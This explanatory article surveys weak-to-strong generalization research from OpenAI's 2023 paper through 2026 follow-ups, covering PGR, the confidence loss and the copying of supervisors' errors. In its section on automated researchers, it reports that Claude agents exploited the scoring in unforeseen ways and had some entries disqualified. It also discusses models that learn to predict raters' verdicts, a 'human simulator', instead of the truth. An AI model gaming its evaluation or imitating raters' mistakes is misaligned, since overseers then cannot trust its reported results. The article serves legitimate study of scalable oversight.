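# OpenAI's weak-to-strong generalization results as evidence on whether larger models learn intended goals

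## The question before 2023 and the experiment built to study it

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a large model learns from a smaller model's labels and becomes more accurate than the smaller model. OpenAI's Superalignment team, formed in 2023 to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, named and measured the effect that December. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) presents this setup as a stand-in for a problem the team expected to face later, when people would have to supervise models smarter than themselves. Writers on AI safety have since cited the results both as a reason to expect larger models to learn what their trainers intend and as a sign that human feedback will stop being enough.

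Companies train assistants such as ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behavior more likely. This works well while the raters can tell good outputs from bad. Burns and colleagues imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Raters cannot check whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant describes it honestly. If they rate it anyway, some of their ratings will be wrong.

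A model trained on such ratings could learn the intended concept, such as whether code is safe, or it could learn to predict whether a person would call the code safe. The two differ only on code that fools raters, which is where an independent verdict would be most useful. In its announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI asked whether a strong model would copy its supervisor's errors or follow the supervisor's "underlying intent."

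### Goals that fit the training data

Researchers had already seen systems learn the wrong thing from feedback that contained no errors. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by trial and error on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skillfully to the right end and generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, and going right seems to have been easier to learn.

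Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent in a new environment stays competent but earns little reward, because it behaves as if it were pursuing something other than the intended objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition to any learning system. Under this broader definition, a model misgeneralizes if it is capable of the intended task in the new setting but instead behaves consistently with a different task. The model need not contain an explicit goal. An agent that gets stuck in a corner does not qualify, because it is no longer competent.

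CoinRun also had a simple fix. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably. Those levels separated the two goals, and the reward on them was correct. A rater who cannot tell safe code from code that merely looks safe cannot apply the same fix, because the rater mislabels the examples that would separate the two concepts.

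### The human simulator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked through this difficulty with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes a plan and forecasts what the security camera will show. Under some plans, the camera shows a safe diamond because someone has tampered with the camera. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, even though nobody watching the video could detect it. The designers therefore add a second component, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation. They train it on people's answers to questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

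They want a "direct translator," a reporter that reads off the predictor's account of events and puts it into human terms. They might instead get a "human simulator," which works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. Wherever the people who label the training data are right, the two reporters give identical answers and so have identical loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The data therefore doesn't determine which one training would find, and Christiano and colleagues saw no obvious way to tell.

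Human mistakes make this problem worse. Suppose people answer 1,000 training questions and get 50 wrong. A perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 answers, while a perfect direct translator matches only 950. Training that rewards only matching these answers therefore favors the simulator.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" presents this as a worst-case argument. It seeks a training method to which no counterexample can be found, so a single plausible failure is enough to reject a candidate. It also considers it plausible on its face that simple training would produce the direct translator, because the predictor has to build up an understanding of the scene in any case, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. The argument therefore leaves open how likely the human simulator is, but it does establish that labels alone cannot rule the simulator out and that wrong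 labels favor it.

### Why labels might only have to elicit

If the labels do not determine what a model learns, the result depends largely on what it already knows from pretraining, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Burns and colleagues reasoned that a model able to write complicated code should already represent whether the code follows the user's instructions. The supervisor's labels then only have to elicit that concept, meaning get the model to use knowledge it already has. In *Weak to Strong Generalization*, a talk for OpenAI's online forum, Burns and Izmailov (2024) described the human's role in the same way, as unlocking a representation of, say, harmful actions that the model should already have from pretraining.

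On this view, flawed labels can be good enough, because a handful of wrong ones will not hide the concept the rest share, provided that the concept is available for training to use. To copy the supervisor, a model would also have to learn its particular pattern of mistakes, which it might never do with limited training.

Unlike a pretrained language model, the CoinRun agent learned from game rewards with no earlier stage in which it might have picked up the concept of a coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, later examined agents trained on the same game and found signs that their internal state did not represent the coin. If that is right, the agents had no concept of the coin for a label to elicit. This is a reason not to apply the CoinRun result directly to pretrained language models, but it also shows how much the hopeful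 argument depends on the model already having the relevant concept.

In 2023, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* assumed that a large model ought to come out of pretraining with a good grasp of the "alignment-relevant tasks" that matter to its developers. In the 2024 conference version, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues made the wording a little more careful by adding "intuitively" and dropping "alignment-relevant."

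There was also a straightforward argument that the student would not outperform its supervisor. Training pushes the student to match the supervisor's labels, and a large network can contain a copy of the small one. Burns and Izmailov pointed out that with unlimited data and perfect optimization, the student should reproduce the supervisor exactly. Any improvement therefore has to come from training that stops short of exact imitation. In a talk days before the paper's release, also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns called it "extremely unclear" what to expect.

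### The experiment

Nobody had a superhuman model to test in 2023, so the team used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system. In one of their tasks, which can illustrate the procedure, the model had to mark a candidate answer to a science question as correct or incorrect.

The team first split the questions in half, keeping related items together. They then finetuned a small pretrained model, which means they trained it further on this particular task, using one half of the questions with the correct labels. The resulting model, called the weak supervisor, does the task better than chance but makes the mistakes one would expect from a small model.

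The supervisor then labeled the other half, which it had not seen. Its predictions, including the errors, are the weak labels. If it had labeled its own training examples, it could have repeated some memorized answers, and the labels would have overstated its ability. On the language tasks the weak labels are probabilities, so the supervisor might give an answer a 0.7 chance of being correct instead of simply marking it correct.

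Next the team finetuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels. In the simplest version, naive finetuning, the student is trained only to match these labels, and training uses no ground-truth labels. On the language tasks, the team even used agreement with weak labels to decide when to stop training.

Last, Burns and colleagues finetuned a second copy of the large model on the correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, which they take as a measure of what the large model can do when it applies its full capabilities to the task. They scored the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on test questions with known answers.

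The vault thought experiment lacks those known answers. In this experiment, a student that perfectly simulated its supervisor would agree with it on every test question and get the same score, while one that had fully learned the intended concept would score close to the ceiling. However, the experiment only works on tasks people can already mark, and no answer key would exist in the situation the team cares about. The researchers also looked at the correct answers many times while they developed their methods. To guard against tuning the methods to the test, they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks during that work.

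Besides 22 language datasets, the team used chess puzzles, in which the model must produce the best move, and reward modeling. A reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and developers use it to train assistants. Reward modeling is therefore the task closest to RLHF as companies practice it, but the team measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences and did not train an assistant with them.

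All the language models are base models from the GPT-4 family, meaning they have only been pretrained. They share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data but differ in size, and their pretraining compute spans seven orders of magnitude, a factor of about ten million. The family does not include the models OpenAI released as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the paper is a model pretrained with roughly as much compute as GPT-2, not the GPT-2 released to the public in 2019.

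### Performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks and model sizes, the team defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only equals its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor. In the 2023 experiments, most students had a PGR between 0 and 1, but the value depended heavily on the task.

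PGR and accuracy can move in opposite directions, as they did in a side experiment on image recognition by Burns and colleagues. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supplied the weak labels. Each student was a simple classifier built on top of a network that had learned from images without labels, either ResNet-50 or the larger, more capable ViT-B/8.

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
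|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up example | 60% | 70% | 80% | 0.50 |
| ResNet-50 student | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 student | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

With the same supervisor, the larger student was 3.5 points more accurate than the smaller one, but its PGR was lower because its ceiling was 11.2 points higher. The gap between student and ceiling grew from 3.0 points to 10.7. The claim that larger models "do better" under weak supervision could mean that they get more answers right or that they come closer to their ceilings, and here only the first is true.

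The PGR is also unstable when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. In another invented example, the supervisor scores 78% and the ceiling is 80%, so one percentage point of noise in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

A middling PGR also doesn't show whether the student makes the same errors as its supervisor. In the earlier made-up example, the student gets 70 questions in 100 right and its supervisor gets 60. The student's 30 errors might all be errors the supervisor made too, which would suggest that it dropped some of the supervisor's mistakes and copied the rest. Or many of them might be new, on questions the supervisor answered correctly. The PGR is 0.5 in both cases, so distinguishing them requires comparing the two models' answers question by question.

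## How much of the gap larger models recovered, from 2023 to 2026

With naive finetuning, student models in the 2023 experiments outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing, on all three kinds of task. The share of the gap they closed varied widely, as did the effect of using a larger student.

PGR was highest on the language benchmarks. Burns and colleagues found a PGR above 0.2 even when the weakest supervisors labeled data for students with many orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and larger students also got more answers right. For the largest students, PGR was often above 0.5. GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, typically recovered about half the gap.

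One reason may be that large models need very little supervision to do these tasks. The team also tried prompting on seven of the benchmarks, giving models an instruction and perhaps a few examples without changing their weights. Most of the smaller models did poorly, but with five correctly labeled examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many tasks as they did after finetuning.

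On chess puzzles, by contrast, the PGR for a given supervisor fell as the student grew. It could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size, but with the smallest supervisors it was near zero, and larger students were hardly more accurate than smaller ones. The pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher, so the models could already solve some puzzles without finetuning. A few strong students trained by much weaker supervisors were less accurate than the same models without it. The PGR does not show this drop, because it compares the student's accuracy with its supervisor's and not with the student's own accuracy before finetuning.

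On the preference data that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models, PGR was usually about 0.1. It almost never exceeded 0.2, even when supervisor and student were close in size, and it stayed roughly level as the size difference grew. Burns and colleagues concluded from their overall results that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work." They did not know why PGR was so much lower on preference data than on the language benchmarks, and listed this as an open question.

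### The confidence loss

The largest improvement came from changing the target that training pushes the student toward. Naive finetuning uses cross-entropy (CE), a measure of error that is lowest when the student's probability equals the one in the weak label. The confidence loss adds a second cross-entropy term:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

For a question with a proposed answer x, f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is correct and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's prediction rounded to yes or no, equal to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the rounded prediction counts.

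The two loss terms together are equivalent to ordinary training on a blended label, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x), where f_w(x) is the supervisor's label and f̂_t(x) is the student's own prediction converted to 0 or 1 by a threshold t. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.3 chance of being correct and the student gives it 0.9. Naive finetuning pulls the student down toward 0.3. If α is 0.75 and the student's 0.9 is above the threshold, it counts as 1, so the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, and the student still classifies the answer as correct.

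In the 2023 experiments, α, the weight on the student's own answers, rose steadily from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The student therefore starts out learning the task from the weak labels alone. Once α reaches 0.75, a weak label alone can no longer reverse the student's answer on that example, because the blended label still gives that answer 0.75 even if the supervisor is certain it is wrong. From then on, the method depends on the student having found the right concept early.

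The team also adjusted the threshold t for each batch so that exactly half the examples round to "correct," which suits datasets the team had already balanced between the two answers. Balancing each batch this way made little difference for most pairs of models but helped significantly in a few settings. It is practical only when there are few possible answers, so it is impractical for choosing a chess move.

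With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor came close to GPT-3.5-level performance. Part of the gain comes from the student repeating fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with naive finetuning, and on some datasets the loss had little effect or hurt performance. Because the largest students also had a higher α, the weight on the confidence loss, that setting rather than size may explain some of the difference between large and small students.

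A method that works best across the widest gaps between supervisor and student would be desirable for supervising superhuman models. But Burns and colleagues reported no comparable gain from it on preference data, where a different technique gave their best results.

### Intermediate models and extra finetuning

In bootstrapping, a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then labels fresh data for the next size up. The hope is that several short steps will lose less than one long one. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess with two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student, using 50,000 new puzzles at each step. The PGR improved, especially for larger students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of flattening as it had before. In preliminary tests, the same procedure gave only small improvements on the language benchmarks and none on preference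 data. This fits the naive results, in which chess was the only task where a wider gap between supervisor and student lowered the PGR.

An extra round of finetuning before the student saw any weak labels helped on preference data. The team trained the student to predict the text of the dataset's conversations, including the responses that people had ranked worst, without using any preference judgments. This was meant to make the relevant concepts more prominent inside the model, so that weak labels could elicit them more easily.

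The extra round of finetuning raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even though the team also gave it to the ceiling model. Stopping training when the student scored best against the correct answers brought the PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, about what naive finetuning achieved on the other tasks. The researchers called this early stopping cheating, however. The extra finetuning also has a weakness, because people or stronger models had written some of the responses, and the text may have carried some of the knowledge that the student was supposed to supply.

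The team tried many other ideas without significant improvement. These included several standard ways to stop a network from fitting bad labels, such as stronger weight decay, dropout and averaging the weights over training. They had not tuned these methods carefully.

### Tests on open models

OpenAI's models and preference data were private, so outside groups had to repeat the work with models anyone can download. In 2024 the interpretability team at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. They tested 25 datasets, including the 22 language tasks from 2023. On four of these, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored nearly perfectly, which left no gap to measure. The PGR was above zero on the other 21.

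EleutherAI's attempts to recover more of the gap mostly failed. Having the trained student relabel its own training data, then training a fresh copy on the new labels, gave no consistent improvement over two rounds. Filtering out suspicious labels did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average difference could be due to chance (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the 2023 result, which showed little benefit from the confidence loss for models of about this size. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training might already elicit nearly everything the student knew about these tasks, and warned that larger models could behave differently.

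In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (May 2026), Le, Cao and colleagues trained reward models on six public preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one. The table shows how much more accurate the student was than its supervisor after naive finetuning, in percentage points.

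| Preference dataset | Llama PGR | Llama gain | Qwen3 PGR | Qwen3 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.32 | +1.71 | −0.88 | −3.06 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 0.99 | +3.13 | 1.73 | +0.45 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.73 | +1.74 | −0.89 | −0.41 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 1.23 | +3.09 | 1.61 | +1.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.46 | +4.91 | about 10 | +0.82 |
| RAIL | 0.56 | +1.03 | −0.19 | −0.51 |

The PGR of about 10 comes from a gain of less than one point, because the ceiling on that dataset was less than a tenth of a point above the supervisor. The Llama figures are easier to interpret and look far better than the 0.1 of 2023, but their ceilings were also only about two to five points above the supervisors, and both Llama models had already been trained as assistants, whereas OpenAI's were base models. Three of the six Qwen3 students did worse than their supervisors. The confidence loss raised the PGR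 in six of the twelve cases and lowered it in the other six.

Le and colleagues also scored each reward model on the other datasets of its kind. Naively finetuned students averaged 1.01 points below the ceiling on the dataset they were trained on and 6.37 points below it on the others. Weak labels account for only 1.15 of those 6.37 points, since models trained on correct labels also transferred badly. A reward model can therefore recover the whole gap on one dataset and still have learned preferences that transfer poorly to others.

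### Nine Claude agents and a PGR of 0.97

The highest figure on preference data comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), a study in which AI agents did the research. The work was done partly through Anthropic's fellowship program, and two of the team, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had also worked on the 2023 paper. A Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a Qwen base model with 4 billion in predicting which of two chat responses people prefer. The test questions came partly from the same sources as the training data and partly from two other collections.

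Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The team then started nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, where it could propose ideas, write code and train models. They shared findings and code through a common forum and store. After five more days, or 800 agent-hours, the agents' best PGR was 0.97. They cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

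The researchers had given each agent a different broad direction, such as reweighting the data. Agents without an assigned direction soon settled on similar ideas and did less well. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, still puts their result at almost three times the human score.

Many of the methods they found draw more on what the strong model already knows than the confidence loss does. One, with a PGR of 0.78, prompts the untrained strong model to say which response is better, using several phrasings and both orders of the responses. It uses the answers to estimate where the supervisor is likely to be wrong, then combines them with the weak labels to produce corrected labels. The student trains on these, and its predictions are used to correct the labels again. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the strong model's internals for a signal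 that stays consistent when the two responses are swapped, and gives more weight to examples where that signal agrees with the weak label.

Wen and colleagues allowed any method that used no correct labels, even if it did not rely on the student generalizing from weak labels. The 0.97 therefore measures how much a determined search can extract from the strong model, not what a model of that size learns by default from flawed feedback.

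A more serious problem is that the agents could check their scores as often as they liked. Their sandboxes contained no labels, but they could send predictions to a server and receive a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set," meaning data used to choose among versions of a method. The chosen version's score is then too high on average, because picking the highest score favors lucky versions as well as good ones. If an agent tries 100 variants that are all worth 0.80, and chance scatters their scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best will score about 0.93. The agents also exploited the scoring in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

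*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later project on reducing known failures such as deception, required agents to send their trained models to a separate evaluator that kept the held-out data isolated.

Results on other tasks are better evidence, because the agents had not developed their methods against those scores. The researchers took two of the methods and adjusted only their settings. According to Anthropic, the best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, about double the best human-tuned result there. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained answers, which were much weaker on code.

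The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat responses people find helpful. It gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. In Anthropic's summary, this is the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it is the label-correcting one, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method with a PGR of 0.97 therefore appears not to have been tested at that scale. On the production data, the base model's own preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured those preferences too crudely, with a single forced choice between A and B, and a richer measure might work better. So far, the method's success on a 4-billion-parameter model has not been reproduced on a much larger one.

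### Larger students and wider gaps

If the supervisor stays the same, a larger student knows more but is also further from its supervisor in size. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found signs that these two changes have opposite effects. Pairing a 3-billion-parameter supervisor with a 7-billion student improved alignment more than pairing a 1.5-billion supervisor with a 3-billion student, but both pairs did better than a 1.5-billion supervisor with a 7-billion student. If both effects are real, it is less surprising that PGR rose with student size on the language benchmarks and fell on chess.

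Whether a weak teacher helps also depends on the test. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) examined a related setting, in which a model learns from another model's predictions during pretraining. Learning from any of the smaller teachers made an 8-billion-parameter student worse at predicting text like its training data, but weak teachers still generally helped on unfamiliar text and later tasks. In similar experiments, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a student beat its smaller teacher only while training data was limited. With enough data, the student's error rose again until it matched the teacher's.

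None of the later studies repeats the 2023 comparison of many student sizes on preference data. EleutherAI did not test preference data, Le and colleagues used one pair of sizes in each model family, and the Claude agents used only one pair. The evidence on how size affects reward modeling, the task closest to RLHF, therefore still comes mainly from OpenAI's private dataset, where naive finetuning did worst.

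## When students drop their supervisors' errors and when they copy them

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer to a test question, because the PGR does not show which of the supervisor's errors the student repeats. After naive finetuning, agreement was consistently high on all three kinds of task, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

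A student that knew every correct answer would agree with its supervisor only where the supervisor was right, so their rate of agreement would equal the supervisor's accuracy. If a student agrees more often than that on yes-or-no questions, it repeats more of the supervisor's errors than it makes new errors of its own. Suppose again that the supervisor gets 60 questions in 100 right, each student 70 and the ceiling model 80. All three students in this table have a PGR of 0.5, but the first repeats 30 of the supervisor's 40 errors and the last repeats 15.

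| Right where the supervisor is right | Right where the supervisor is wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 90% |
| 50 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 70% |
| 45 of 60 | 25 of 40 | 60% |

A student can share its supervisor's error without copying it, because some questions are hard for both models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating copying by looking at questions that the supervisor got wrong but the ceiling model, the student's pretrained model finetuned on correct labels, got right. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of the language tasks from OpenAI's 2023 paper, using the confidence loss. The students answered 71.9% of these questions correctly and gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28% or so.

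The students were also right on 42.2% of the questions where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that the supervisor had and the student lacked. If so, the supervisor was teaching the student rather than eliciting what it already knew. Some of it could be chance, since two finetuning runs of one model can differ on borderline questions. But the supervisors did have knowledge to pass on, since they averaged 79.2% after their own finetuning, while the students averaged 75.1% before theirs.

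### Larger students copy fewer errors

In the 2023 experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them. On the language benchmarks, the difference was especially clear on questions the supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data. Earlier research on distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, had found a similar difficulty even when the learner had ample capacity.

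Larger students also agreed less with their supervisors on chess and preference data. This is weaker evidence that they learned the intended concept, because new mistakes by the student can also lower agreement. On chess, larger students of the smallest supervisors agreed with them less but were hardly more accurate. On the language benchmarks, agreement fell while accuracy rose, as one would expect if the students were replacing their supervisors' errors with correct answers.

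The confidence loss further reduced students' agreement with their supervisors, mainly on questions the supervisors got wrong. In a handful of the settings where it worked best, students matched the correct answers, which they had never seen, more often than they matched their supervisors. For these tasks, this is the most direct evidence in the 2023 results that a student learned the intended concept instead of its supervisor's version of it.

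### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Copying also depends on how long training lasts. On preference data, the researchers trained each student for a single pass, so it could not memorize labels through repetition. Accuracy typically rose throughout when student and supervisor were close in size, but when the gap was large, it often rose at first and then began to drop well before the pass ended. The student seems to have learned the concept first and the supervisor's characteristic mistakes later.

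Stopping training at the best point, which requires the correct answers to identify, raised the PGR by about 0.05 on preference data and 0.15 on the language benchmarks. Agreement with the weak labels was a poor guide to when to stop, and using it left the PGR on the language benchmarks about 0.10 below what the correct answers would have allowed. The confidence loss made the stopping point matter less, cutting the advantage of using the correct answers from about 0.15 to about 0.05 when the gap between supervisor and student was large.

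Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived a bound that shows why long training is a problem:

student's error ≥ supervisor's error − C · √D

D measures how much the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's, and C is a constant. Naive finetuning trains the student to make D small, which leaves less room for improvement. The bound does not guarantee that disagreement helps, since a student can disagree and be wrong.

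In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), Oh, Song and Yun reproduced the rise and fall in the student's accuracy using small image-style networks. The supervisor could learn only the easy features of the data, while the student could learn the hard ones too. With abundant data, the student reached almost no test error while still disagreeing with many of the supervisor's labels. When the researchers kept training the student until it matched all of those labels, its test error rose back to near the supervisor's.

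Adding more weak labels, like training for longer, can lead a student to copy its teacher's errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied linear regression with a student no more powerful than its teacher. The student improved on the teacher only when the number of labels fell within a certain range. Below that range it had too little signal to learn from, and above it the student reproduced the teacher's noise. This resembles the finding in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that a student's advantage over a smaller teacher disappears with enough data. But extra labels helped in Zeinalpour and Najafi's second model, where the student's limited width kept the teacher's errors out.

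### What a probe finds inside the student

A student that gives a wrong answer may still hold information about the right one. Burns and colleagues looked for this information with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input and leave the model unchanged. If a probe performs well, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to pick out the answer. The team averaged the results over some of the language tasks.

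| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe the base model, using correct labels | 72% |
| Finetune on weak labels, then probe using correct labels | 78% |
| Finetune the whole model on correct labels | 82% |

Finetuning on partly wrong labels closed six points of the ten-point accuracy gap between the first probe and full finetuning. The second probe was also noticeably more accurate than the answers that naively finetuned students gave. Weak supervision apparently made the correct answer easier to find inside the model, even on questions where the model's output was wrong.

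This supports the idea that labels with errors can still elicit a concept, and it suggests that some of a student's mistakes arise late, when it turns its internal state into an answer. However, the probe needed correct labels to find the right combination of activations. A probe trained only on weak labels could learn to reproduce the supervisor's judgment, just as the student's output does. The 78% accuracy also doesn't prove that the model has a single internal representation of "this answer is correct," since the probe could be combining several partial clues.

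The 2023 team used this result to propose a method that first finetunes on weak labels and then searches the activations by simpler means. One of the Claude agents' best methods also searches the strong model's activations without using correct labels.

### Different errors at the same accuracy

The supervisors in all these results make the errors of small language models. To see how much that matters, Burns and colleagues made artificial sets of weak labels by flipping enough correct labels to match a real supervisor's accuracy. In one set they flipped labels at random, and in others they flipped those on the longest questions, the shortest questions, or the questions where the ceiling model was least confident or most confidently correct. Students' results varied widely from set to set, even though every set had the same share of errors.

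When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training. Nothing about a question predicts whether its label has been flipped, so as long as most labels are right, the student's best guess is the correct answer. Errors on the longest questions follow an easy rule to learn, and students began copying them much sooner than they copied a real supervisor's errors.

A second experiment separated the two effects. The team trained linear classifiers on a language model's activations on a set of science questions. The student could use every feature, while each supervisor could use only the first few. The student could therefore reproduce its supervisor perfectly by ignoring the extra features. It came close to doing so, and was little more accurate than its supervisor. When the team replaced the supervisor's errors with random ones at the same rate, the student became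 substantially more accurate than its labels.

They then took a supervisor that used 300 features and added random errors to its labels. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the errors were added. It had copied the supervisor's systematic errors but not the random ones.

In the most extreme test, the researchers ended every prompt with a sentence that stated whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct and asked what the model thought. The student could then imitate the supervisor just by repeating its verdict. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with naive finetuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, though the confidence loss still helped on several tasks.

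### Imitation saliency

The last test matters because future models may find it easy to imitate people. Pretraining on human writing rewards a model for predicting what people would say, but it gave the 2023 students little incentive to learn what a much smaller language model would say about a science question. Burns and colleagues call this difference imitation saliency and acknowledge that it may have inflated their results. They conjecture that, of two models equally good at a task, the one better at imitating its supervisor will generalize worse under naive finetuning.

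In OpenAI's 2023 experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, perhaps because small models' errors were hard for them to learn. This trend could reverse with human supervisors if larger models are also better at predicting human judgments, since human errors could then become easier to copy as models grow. The limiting case is Christiano and colleagues' human simulator, a model that answers questions as a human would, including the human's mistakes.

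How far students would copy human supervisors' errors depends on which mistakes people make. A rater's occasional slips are close to random, so a student should average them out. A consistent bias is more dangerous. Goel and colleagues note that AI judges tend to favor verbose text and that human annotators sometimes do too. Such a bias resembles the errors on the longest questions, which students quickly learned to copy.

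The prompt experiment probably overstates the danger, because it gives the student the supervisor's answer to every question, including the test questions. A real model would have to work out the supervisor's answer, and it might find the correct one just as easily. A larger model could still copy errors despite knowing the truth better, because it may also be better at predicting what raters will say. The OpenAI team suggested in 2023 checking whether the results hold when people supply the labels, for instance by having third graders supervise the strongest models.

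### Which errors a student inherits

Since 2023, theorists have tried to state which errors a student will copy. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that students can correct wrong labels when they cannot fit a supervisor's mistakes without making other errors. Suppose a supervisor mislabels one film review but labels most of its close paraphrases correctly. A student that treats paraphrases alike could copy the mistake only by getting the paraphrases wrong too, so it fits the supervisor's labels better overall by labeling the review correctly.

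The student's own representation therefore matters as much as the labels. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the supervisor is a pair of rules that label a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce these rules exactly and learn nothing more, whereas one built on a pretrained representation of sentences improves on the rules and also does reasonably well on reviews that contain neither word.

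Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for a simpler kind of student, one that fits the weak labels as closely as it can using a fixed set of features. They split the supervisor's squared error into a part I that those features can express and a part F that they cannot:

supervisor's error = I + F

student's error = I + A

The student inherits I in full and filters out F. The remaining term, A, is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The student does better than its supervisor exactly when F is larger than A. In their two-dimensional example, A is 2 and the supervisors' average error is 5 in both cases.

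| Case | Inherited (I) | Filtered out (F) | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly filterable errors | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Mostly imitable errors | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Two students whose supervisors are equally accurate can therefore end up differently, one better than its supervisor and the other worse. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) derives a similar result for high-dimensional linear regression, where the supervisor's error passes to the student in full in the directions the student learns and shrinks in the others.

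Unlabeled data is not always enough to tell which case applies. Li and Cai construct two situations that differ only in the correct answers. The inputs, supervisors and trained students are the same, but a student's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. No method can distinguish the two without correct labels, however much unlabeled data it has. A limited number of correct labels can be enough, but they may be hard to get for superhuman tasks.

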